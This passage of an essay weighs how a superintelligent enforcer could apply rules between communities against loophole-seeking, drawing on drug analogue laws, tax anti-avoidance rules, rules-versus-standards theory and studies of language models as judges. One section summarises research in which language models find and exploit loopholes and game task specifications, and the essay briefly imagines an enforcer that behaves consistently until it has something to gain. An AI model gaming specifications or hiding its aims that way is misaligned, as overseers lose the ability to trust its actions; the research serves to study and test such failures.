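Maass finds that salami tactics are more attractive when retaliation would do serious harm and nobody is likely to reverse the gain. Neither condition is likely to hold under an enforcer that can cancel a single land sale without hurting anyone. Schelling notes that deterrence usually fails because someone thinks the threatening government has left itself a way to avoid acting. An enforcer that always acts would not give anyone reason to think this. Salami tactics should therefore work less well against it than against human governments,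 provided the rules let it respond to small acts.

The rules can't let the superintelligence respond every time someone lights a lamp or buys a farm, because people need to be able to do these things. Its makers could instead set a cumulative limit, under which community A's citizens may never own more than 10 per cent of community B. A might then acquire 9 per cent of the land, 9 per cent of the water rights and 9 per cent of the votes, or found three friendly communities that each buy 9 per cent of the land. A harmless family from A would also be unable to buy land in B if earlier buyers had used up the limit.

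### Drug bans and new drugs

Chemists have behaved much like the AI in Arbital's story. Where a law bans drugs by listing them, a chemist can alter a molecule slightly and sell the result until somebody adds it to the list. Dealers in California did this with variants of the opioid fentanyl in the early 1980s.

Congress responded with the Controlled Substances Analogue Enforcement Act of 1986, which treats certain substances as if they were on the strictest list. Courts have mostly read it to cover substances that sellers intend for human consumption and that are substantially similar to a strictly controlled drug in both structure and effect. Sellers began labeling their packets "not for human consumption" and calling the contents bath salts or plant food. Chemists also disagree about how similar two molecules are, and in 1992 a federal judge in Colorado dismissed charges over one drug partly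 for that reason.

In Europe, the number of new drugs reported for the first time rose from 24 in 2009 to 101 in 2014, then fell to 26 in 2023. The European Union's drugs agency, EUDA (2026), counted 50 in 2025 and now monitors 1,050 substances. Some substitutions closely followed bans, though makers also introduce new drugs to compete on price and strength. In 2019, for example, China, a major source of these drugs, banned fentanyl's relatives as a class. New fentanyls then became rare in Europe, and nitazenes, opioids with a different structure, spread instead. Some nitazenes are stronger than fentanyl, so a substitute can be more dangerous than the drug it replaces.

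Older substitutes often stay on the market too. According to EUDA's *European Drug Report 2026*, 40 new benzodiazepines, a family of sedatives, had appeared in Europe by 2025, and authorities seized 27 of them in 2024.

Britain also relied on a list of banned drugs, and had banned over 500 new substances this way by 2018, according to the Home Office (2018). In May 2016 it added the Psychoactive Substances Act, which defines drugs by their effect, partly to end the "cat and mouse" game between chemists and lawmakers. The Act bans making or supplying anything that can affect someone's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. It exempts alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, food, medicines and drugs already on the older list.

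The Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) found that shops had stopped selling the drugs openly and that far fewer adults were using them. It reported no known harm to the trade in exempt products. But street dealers had taken over much of the selling, use remained high among prisoners and homeless people, and new substances kept appearing, though this finding came from a small number of samples. The Home Office couldn't prove that the law had caused any of these changes, because the law applied to the whole country at once.

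*Psychoactive substances act* (2018), by Transform, which campaigns for drug law reform, called the same review an admission of extensive failure. That seems too harsh given the fall in use, but the law did fail to end the cycle of bans and new drugs designed to avoid them.

The Home Office suggests two reasons why new drugs kept appearing. Penalties under the older list are heavier, so chemists still gain by avoiding it, and they also sell to countries with other laws. An enforcer with the same rules everywhere would remove the second reason. It would still have to watch for differences in penalties, because A will secretly buy land rather than arm a faction if buying land carries the lighter penalty.

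Exemptions can become loopholes too. Sellers of nitrous oxide argued that it was exempt as a medicine. The Court of Appeal disagreed, because the canisters were not made for medical use and the sellers intended them purely for recreation. If the enforcer exempted flood warnings from the ban on broadcasts, A might keep broadcasting by issuing very long flood warnings.

The British law is encouraging because it was very broad yet seems to have stopped little innocent trade. But rules between communities would often be harder to apply, because there is no equivalent of the laboratory test for whether a powder affects the nervous system that would show whether a teacher's kindness is part of a plan to absorb B.

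### Language models that find loopholes

A could also use machines to search the rules for loopholes. In 1981 Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, won a naval war game with a fleet that no human player would have chosen. The organisers changed the rules, but Lenat reported that the changes created more loopholes than they removed, and Eurisko won again the next year.

Language models can search rules written in ordinary prose for loopholes. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) took 32 real sets of rules, on subjects such as air tickets and drug patents, and removed amendments that had closed known loopholes. They trained a model to score well under each set in a simulation, without telling it to look for loopholes. Whenever it found one, they added a rule against it and continued.

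The trained model found loopholes matching 61 per cent of the missing amendments. Without the training, the same model matched 43 per cent when prompted repeatedly with a growing list of bans. One plan for cheap flights matched nine of the ten amendments in its set. It included booking a flight with a connection in the city the traveller wanted to visit, and taking only hand luggage so he could skip the rest of the journey.

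Increasing the penalties up to twentyfold delayed the first discovery but barely changed how many loopholes the model found. When Liu and colleagues extended five runs from 10 rounds to 100, the best scores mostly came early, but the model kept finding loopholes. Later loopholes often used the same trick in wording that sounded more compliant.

All of the historical loopholes were public, so the model may have read about them before the experiment. Liu and colleagues also planted loopholes in rules for invented worlds. Training found 52 per cent of these, while asking the untrained model for many answers found 61 per cent. The study is therefore better evidence that models can apply known tricks than that training makes them good at inventing new ones. Another AI simulated the results and judged the matches, although it agreed with human judges on 93 of 100 pairs.

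Other studies point the same way:

- Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, report that a model identified an apparently new way to reduce American taxes.
- Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, gave models a goal that conflicted with an ambiguous instruction. The stronger models noticed the ambiguity and used it to pursue their goal.
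- *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that every leading model in its tests sometimes scored well by doing things the task's designers didn't want. In four pairs of open models, training in reasoning raised the rate by between 32 and 170 per cent.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) cautions that a model's tendency to exploit flaws in one setting doesn't predict what it will do in another. So A can't infer from these results how well a model would do against the framework rules, but A could easily find out by trying one.

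The enforcer's makers could use such a model too. Liu and colleagues suggest testing rules this way before they take effect, with human experts checking the findings. The makers could have a model play A through a thousand simulated years and fix the wording of the rules after each run. But they have to stop once they adopt the rules, while A can keep searching for loopholes with better models for as long as the rules last.

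### A cleverer enforcer with an old text

In a comment on Arbital's article, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano agreed with most of it but drew a different lesson. He took it as an argument against one kind of design, in which an AI maximises an explicitly defined goal and its programmers rule out bad solutions one by one. He thought this design was hopeless for many reasons, so reasonable people would mostly be working on others. Yudkowsky answered that advanced AIs will probably search a rich space of options for the best one whatever their design, even if they are the kind Christiano favoured, which does what its overseers would approve of.

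Christiano's reply is reasonable for machines, because people can choose how to build them. But nobody designed A, so the enforcer's makers cannot choose its ambitions. They can still follow his advice by writing rules that don't rely only on a list of bans. They might add a general rule against avoidance, or list what A may do instead of what it may not.

His advice also applies to the enforcer. If its makers told it to minimise violations, it would search for unblocked strategies itself. It might keep A's people and B's people from ever meeting, since people who never meet can't wrong each other.

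In Arbital's story, the AI that searches for loopholes becomes more intelligent than the people who write the bans. A superintelligence enforcing rules between communities would instead be far more intelligent than the lawyers searching for loopholes, and it would foresee most of A's moves. This is a great advantage if it is allowed to amend the rules or interpret them by their purpose. It could then close a dozen similar loopholes at once, and word the ban on weapons so that the shepherds keep their rifles. But it would still need to know the purpose of the rules. If its makers never decided whether A may absorb B by sending good teachers, the enforcer could predict the year B would disappear without knowing whether to prevent it.

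The advantage mostly disappears if the enforcer may only apply the text as written. Its intelligence would still help it catch secret violations, such as purchases through local agents after the ban on foreign ownership. But if the text allowed the teachers, the enforcer would have to let them in, even if it had heard A's leaders explain what they were for. A's lawyers would only have to outwit the people who wrote the rules, who may have died centuries ago, rather than the enforcer.

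The enforcer could instead propose amendments for the communities to vote on. These votes would have the same weaknesses as votes inside B, since A could block an amendment that needed unanimity, or set up small communities to help it win a majority. A could also keep buying farms until the vote, unless the enforcer is allowed to suspend doubtful practices in the meantime. Delaying a farm sale would do little damage, but a flood warning delayed until after the vote could come too late.

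## Standards and judgment in place of fixed definitions

In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule clearly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it also covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. General words like "vehicle" have a core of settled cases surrounded by doubtful ones, and somebody has to decide the doubtful cases because the word's meaning doesn't settle them. Hart later called this feature "open texture".

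In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart gave two reasons why lawmakers can't decide every case in advance. They don't know what combinations of facts the future will bring, and they haven't fully settled what they want. The people who banned vehicles from a park wanted quiet and were thinking of cars. When a child arrives with an electric toy car, they have to decide for the first time how much quiet to give up for the child's enjoyment. A superintelligence might well have foreseen the toy car, but foresight alone wouldn't settle how much quiet to give up.

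The framework rules could therefore rely less on lists. They could forbid unreasonable payments instead of particular kinds of payment, and leave the enforcer to decide which payments are unreasonable.

### What rules and standards cost

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a judge decides what a standard requires afterwards. A rule therefore takes more work to write, but a standard takes more work to use, because people have to predict how a judge will apply it and the judge has to work out the answer in each case. Rules tend to take less work overall for acts that happen often, and standards for rare ones.

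Suppose a rule about payments costs 1,000 to write and each payer spends 1 on looking it up. A standard costs 100 to write, but each payment costs 4 in legal advice beforehand and 6 for a judge's decision afterwards. For n payments, the totals are:

Rule: 1,000 + n

Standard: 100 + 10n

The rule is cheaper if there are more than 100 payments. If a superintelligence decides cases at no cost, the standard costs only 100 + 4n, and the rule is cheaper only above 300 payments. But such a superintelligence can presumably also draft at no cost. The rule then costs n and the standard 4n, so the rule is cheaper for any number of payments.

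People would still have to find out what they may do, but that effort could also disappear if anyone could ask the enforcer and get a reliable answer at once. Kaplow points out that how detailed a law is and when its content is decided are separate questions, so a rule need not be crude. If answers were this easy to get, the enforcer could apply a rule with a million exceptions that nobody reads, and people would hardly notice whether it was a rule or a standard. Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* predicts a similar convergence, towards "computable standards and dynamic rules".

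An enforcer's ability to think quickly doesn't make it easier for communities to agree on what the law is for. If A and B disagree about whether B's survival matters apart from its members' wishes, they still have to negotiate. People also have to check that the enforcer is deciding honestly, which may become harder as its reasoning becomes more complex.

### Instructions as an incomplete contract

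*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI's instructions to a contract. A complete contract would specify what the agent gets for every action in every situation. Nobody can write one, because people can't foresee every situation, some things are hard to describe or verify, and drafting takes time. The paper argues that the goals programmers give an AI are incomplete for much the same reasons.

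Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase is in its way, the robot knocks it over, because breaking it doesn't reduce the reward. A human worker whose contract doesn't mention vases would walk around it, because she might have to pay for the vase or lose her job, and she would feel ashamed of breaking it. Law and custom have added an implied term to her contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that an AI needs to be able to predict what the people around it would condemn. They don't think programmers can simply give it a community's values, since writing them down would be as impossible as writing a complete contract.

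The proposal works best when the people around the AI share customs. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that the boxes might contain urgent medical supplies, or that the vase might be sacred. A and B may have no shared custom to settle what the rules leave out. An enforcer that follows A's customs would treat paying people to move as ordinary business, while one that follows B's might treat it as an attack on the family.

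Gaps can also be deliberate. The parties may expect to renegotiate, or may want a third party to fill the gap later, when it will know more, which is a sensible reason to leave some matters to the enforcer. But one party may keep quiet about a gap it has noticed. If A's negotiators had already thought of a way to empty B, they would have been unlikely to mention it while the makers were drafting the rules.

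### A bonus for emptying B

Suppose the rules require A to keep any offer open and to give latecomers the same terms, and A complies. It offers a year's wages to anyone in B who moves, and a second year's wages to each of them if at least 401 people come. B has 1,000 members and needs 600 to run its irrigation, so the bonus becomes payable just when B has too few people left to run it. The bonus also gives everyone who moves a reason to press their neighbours to follow. A says it chose 401 because a new town needs that many people to support a school.

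The rules don't forbid the bonus, and A has had plenty of practice at finding such gaps. The makers could have prepared for this in several ways.

Many countries have a general anti-avoidance rule for taxes. Parliament adopted Britain's in 2013. It applies when saving tax is a main purpose of an arrangement, and when entering into or carrying out the arrangement "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". Lawyers call this the double reasonableness test, because the judge asks whether anyone could reasonably think the scheme was reasonable, not whether it was. Contrived steps count against a scheme, as does exploiting a shortcoming in the law. Before using the rule, the tax authority must ask an independent panel for its opinion, which courts must consider but need not follow.

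The panel's first opinion, published in 2017, found a scheme that rewarded employees with gold unreasonable. Most of its later opinions have also gone against the taxpayer. This is weak evidence about how the rule works in close cases, because the tax authority decides which schemes to refer and presumably picks bad ones. Also, nobody can count the schemes that advisers decided not to sell.

Under such a rule, A's basic offer would probably be allowed, but the bonus might not be, because tying it to the collapse of B's irrigation looks contrived. The school would help A's defence. A larger problem is that the British panel's members work within one tax system and largely share its professional habits. If only reasonable people in A have to approve a payment, A can do almost anything its citizens like, but if reasonable people in B have to approve it too, B can veto nearly everything.

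**Interpretation by purpose.** The enforcer could interpret the rule on equal terms by asking what it is for. Hart's critic Lon Fuller applied this approach to Hart's ban on vehicles in the park. He imagined local patriots who want to put a working Second World War truck on a pedestal there as a memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle, but it is hard to say whether the ban covers it without asking what the ban is meant to prevent.

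*Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) describes experiments in which both a rule's wording and its purpose affected whether ordinary people thought a visitor had broken it. The rule banned wearing shoes in a flat, to keep the floor clean. A visitor in brand-new shoes broke the wording without harming the purpose, while others complied with the wording but defeated its purpose.

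If the rule on equal terms exists to prevent a rush to leave, the enforcer should ban A's bonus but allow the basic offer. If it exists to keep B from collapsing, the basic offer is questionable too. If it exists only to give each member a fair choice, A may be able to keep both. The makers could help by recording their purposes, some worked examples, and which purpose takes priority when two conflict.

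**Permitting only listed acts.** The European Union lets food manufacturers use only additives on an approved list, so a chemist can't get around a ban by slightly altering the additive. The framework rules could similarly let A pay the actual cost of moving and nothing else. That would stop the bonus, but it would also stop anything the makers forgot to list, perhaps including a reward for the doctor who crossed the border to save a drowning child. A could also disguise the bonus as something on the list, such as high wages for easy work. The method works better for narrow activities where delay does little harm, such as handling plague samples, than for everything two communities might do together.

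**Compensation or bargaining.** The enforcer could let A go ahead in unclear cases if it pays for the damage. If 401 people leave and the canals fail, the other 599 each fall from 25 to 10 on the earlier scale of well-being:

599 × 15 = 8,985

If each newcomer is worth 10 to A after all its costs, A gains 4,010 and will drop the plan unless B's cheap land is worth at least another 4,975 to it. This spares the enforcer from deciding whether the bonus is aggression or manipulation. But the enforcer does have to decide that B's remaining members deserve compensation when their neighbours leave, which a community that believes in free competition would dispute. For some of those members, no payment would make up for losing the village.

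Another option is to make A bargain with B's council before offering a bonus. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that an initial contract sets the terms on which people bargain over a new one. If the bonus is lawful until the two sides agree, A can take its time. If it is unlawful until then, the council can demand nearly everything A would gain. The council might also trade away an offer that its own members wanted.

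**A hypothetical panel.** The rules could require the enforcer to decide unclear cases as a particular panel would. The panel might be 21 people, chosen by lot from communities with no stake in the case, who hear both sides for a month. The enforcer would usually predict their verdict and occasionally convene a real panel to check its predictions. The panel's vote, predicted or real, would decide whether A's bonus is allowed. This method handles cases nobody foresaw, but the makers still have to choose who sits on the panel, what it hears and how many votes are enough.

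### What knowledge can settle

The enforcer can find out whether A is really building a town, whether a school needs 401 residents, and whether anyone in A's government mentioned B's canals.

If people who know all these facts still disagree about whether emptying a community with generous offers is wrong, the facts don't settle the question. The word "aggression" may have no settled application here, just as "vehicle" had none for the toy car. Predicting how a panel would vote turns part of this dispute into a question of fact, but the answer may depend on who is on the panel.

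Suppose that 60 per cent of those eligible for the panel would allow the bonus after hearing the arguments, and that each votes independently. A random panel of 21 would then forbid it about 17 per cent of the time. Even if the enforcer predicted every panel's decision perfectly, the decision would still depend on who was drawn. A much larger panel would almost always allow the bonus, but only because it would reflect the majority's view more reliably, not because the other 40 per cent had made a factual mistake.

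Experiments can partly show how well a text reveals what its makers wanted. In *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), Arbel and Hoffman hid negotiated terms in real contracts and asked people and language models to predict them from the rest of the document. Ordinary people were right about half the time, twice the rate expected by chance. Practising lawyers were right 59 per cent of the time, and language models 88 per cent. When the parties had chosen something unusual, the models' accuracy fell to about 60 per cent, still better than any of the human groups.

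This is encouraging for an enforcer that must interpret an old text. But Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about such deals, and only a third from the contract's wording. A model can learn these expectations from many leases or sales, whereas there may be only one set of framework rules. Arbel and Hoffman also limit their claim to cases where the parties did not deliberately disagree. Governments agreed on the phrase "substantial involvement" in their definition of aggression because each could read it differently. If the makers of the framework rules did the same, they had no shared meaning for the enforcer to recover.

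### Language models as judges

Judges have begun to consult language models about what words mean. Kevin Newsom, an American appellate judge, asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) warns that a model's answer to such a question can present a contested choice as a fact about language and leave out the rival readings the parties are arguing over. Pruss and Allen, in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, likewise reject the hope that models can make judging more objective by supplying evidence of what legal texts mean.

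Several studies have compared models' judgments with people's. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 26 models for the legally reasonable amount of 25 things, such as the length of a police traffic stop in minutes. They put each question to each model 20 times. They also surveyed 500 people, about half of whom gave reasonable amounts while the rest gave ideal ones.

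The models' answers mostly fell within the range of the human answers but varied less, and a model sometimes treated a standard as a fixed rule. The models also tended to favour governments and corporations, and their answers were closer to those of white, male, older and more educated respondents. Patel and colleagues call these findings preliminary. If they hold, an enforcer built in A might apply "reasonable" in A's sense without being told to.

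Earlier experiments on the ordinary meaning of legal words were less favourable. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) found that models' answers were not robust and correlated at best moderately with people's judgments. Arbel and Hoffman quote the law professor Jonathan Choi, who found models' legal judgments "highly sensitive to prompt phrasing". A's lawyers could exploit a judge with this weakness by choosing how to phrase their questions.

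Even identical wording doesn't guarantee the same answer. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) put 500 hard questions from real cases to the same models repeatedly. The models sometimes gave different answers about who should win, even at the setting meant to make them as predictable as possible. Newer models have replaced the ones tested, so the problem may have shrunk.

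By contrast, *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* found that models' sentences in two fictional criminal cases varied much less than those of 123 retired judges. These results are compatible, because a model can give similar sentences each time and still change its answer about which side wins a close case.

Models can also each be consistent but disagree with one another. *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes asking five AI systems whether someone should break a contract when a better opportunity comes along and the other side would get full compensation. GPT-5 recommended breaking it 100 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 3.9 per cent of the time. Whoever chose between these two models would have largely decided the case. Arbel and Hoffman suggest that parties name the model in their contract. Communities could name one in the framework rules, but A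 would test the candidate models first.

Models also tend towards formalism, applying rules strictly and ignoring other considerations. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that earlier researchers had given to 31 American federal judges. The experiment varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Sympathy influenced the judges, but GPT-4o, like law students tested earlier, responded strongly to precedent and not to sympathy. Posner and Saran changed their instructions to try to make the model decide more like a human judge, but this did not work.

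*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) reports the same rigidity in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions by three models, which it compares with decisions by laypeople, lawyers and judges. People balanced the law against the justice of the case. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the law when told to be just. The models were somewhat less rigid when asked to predict what judges would decide instead of deciding themselves.

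Formalism isn't always a fault, since a court shouldn't acquit a defendant of war crimes because he is charming. But if the enforcer behaved like these models, one line in its instructions could decide A's case. It would allow the bonus if told to follow the law, because no rule forbids it, but if told to be just, it might forbid the bonus and ignore A's reliance on the text. The hypothetical panel may be a better instruction, because the enforcer would have to predict what the panel would decide.

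### Living under a standard

A standard makes it harder for communities to plan. Suppose a hospital in community A would gain 15 by paying a doctor's moving costs, but sees a 20 per cent chance that the enforcer will call this improper and fine it 100. The expected fine is 20, so the hospital doesn't make the offer, even though almost everyone would approve of it. Cautious communities give up harmless projects that bolder ones risk.

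The usual remedy is an advance ruling, in which an authority says beforehand whether a plan is lawful. American taxpayers can ask for one on many questions, but Britain did not set up a formal clearance procedure for its general anti-avoidance rule. A superintelligent enforcer could answer everyone who asked.

Free answers would also help A find the limit. Suppose the enforcer forbids bonuses above some limit between 0 and 1,000 coins. If A asks about 500, then about 250 or 750 depending on the answer, and keeps halving the range, it can locate the limit to within a coin in ten questions. To make this harder, the enforcer could answer questions only about real plans, require A to disclose its purpose and everything else it is doing in B, and withdraw the ruling if A left something out. The hospital could easily meet these conditions, but A's government would have to explain its interest in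 the canals.

The other drawback of a standard is that it gives the enforcer discretion. An enforcer with the power to forbid whatever is unreasonable could forbid almost anything, including criticism of itself. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that legal systems restrain interpretation through safeguards such as open review by appeal courts, and that current methods of training AI have nothing comparable. It proposes rewriting ambiguous rules until interpreters disagree less, and giving the AI fixed principles of interpretation. Both would narrow the enforcer's discretion, but the enforcer would still have to interpret the principles.

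Publishing reasons would let communities criticise a decision and predict the next one, but it is less useful if those reasons did not produce the decision. The law professor Eric Posner raises this doubt about present models in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, and a superintelligence could presumably write a convincing opinion for either side. One test would be to show people its published reasons and ask them to predict its decisions in a hundred new cases. If they did no better than people who had never seen the reasons, the reasons would be of little use. This test would expose empty reasons, but it would not detect an enforcer that behaved consistently until it had something important to gain.

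Milder penalties in unclear cases would help the hospital. If the worst outcome were having to give up its gain of 15, its expected loss would be only 3, and it would make the offer. But A could then try one doubtful scheme after another, keeping the gains from those that passed and losing nothing on the rest. The British rule at first only took back the tax saved, but in 2016 Parliament added a penalty of 60 per cent. The enforcer could fine only communities that hide a plan or repeat one it has already forbidden.

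Taking back A's gain would not refill B's canals or bring back families who had settled elsewhere. So the enforcer would have to suspend payments under schemes like the bonus before ruling on them. If A really was building a town, the suspension would delay the opening of its school.
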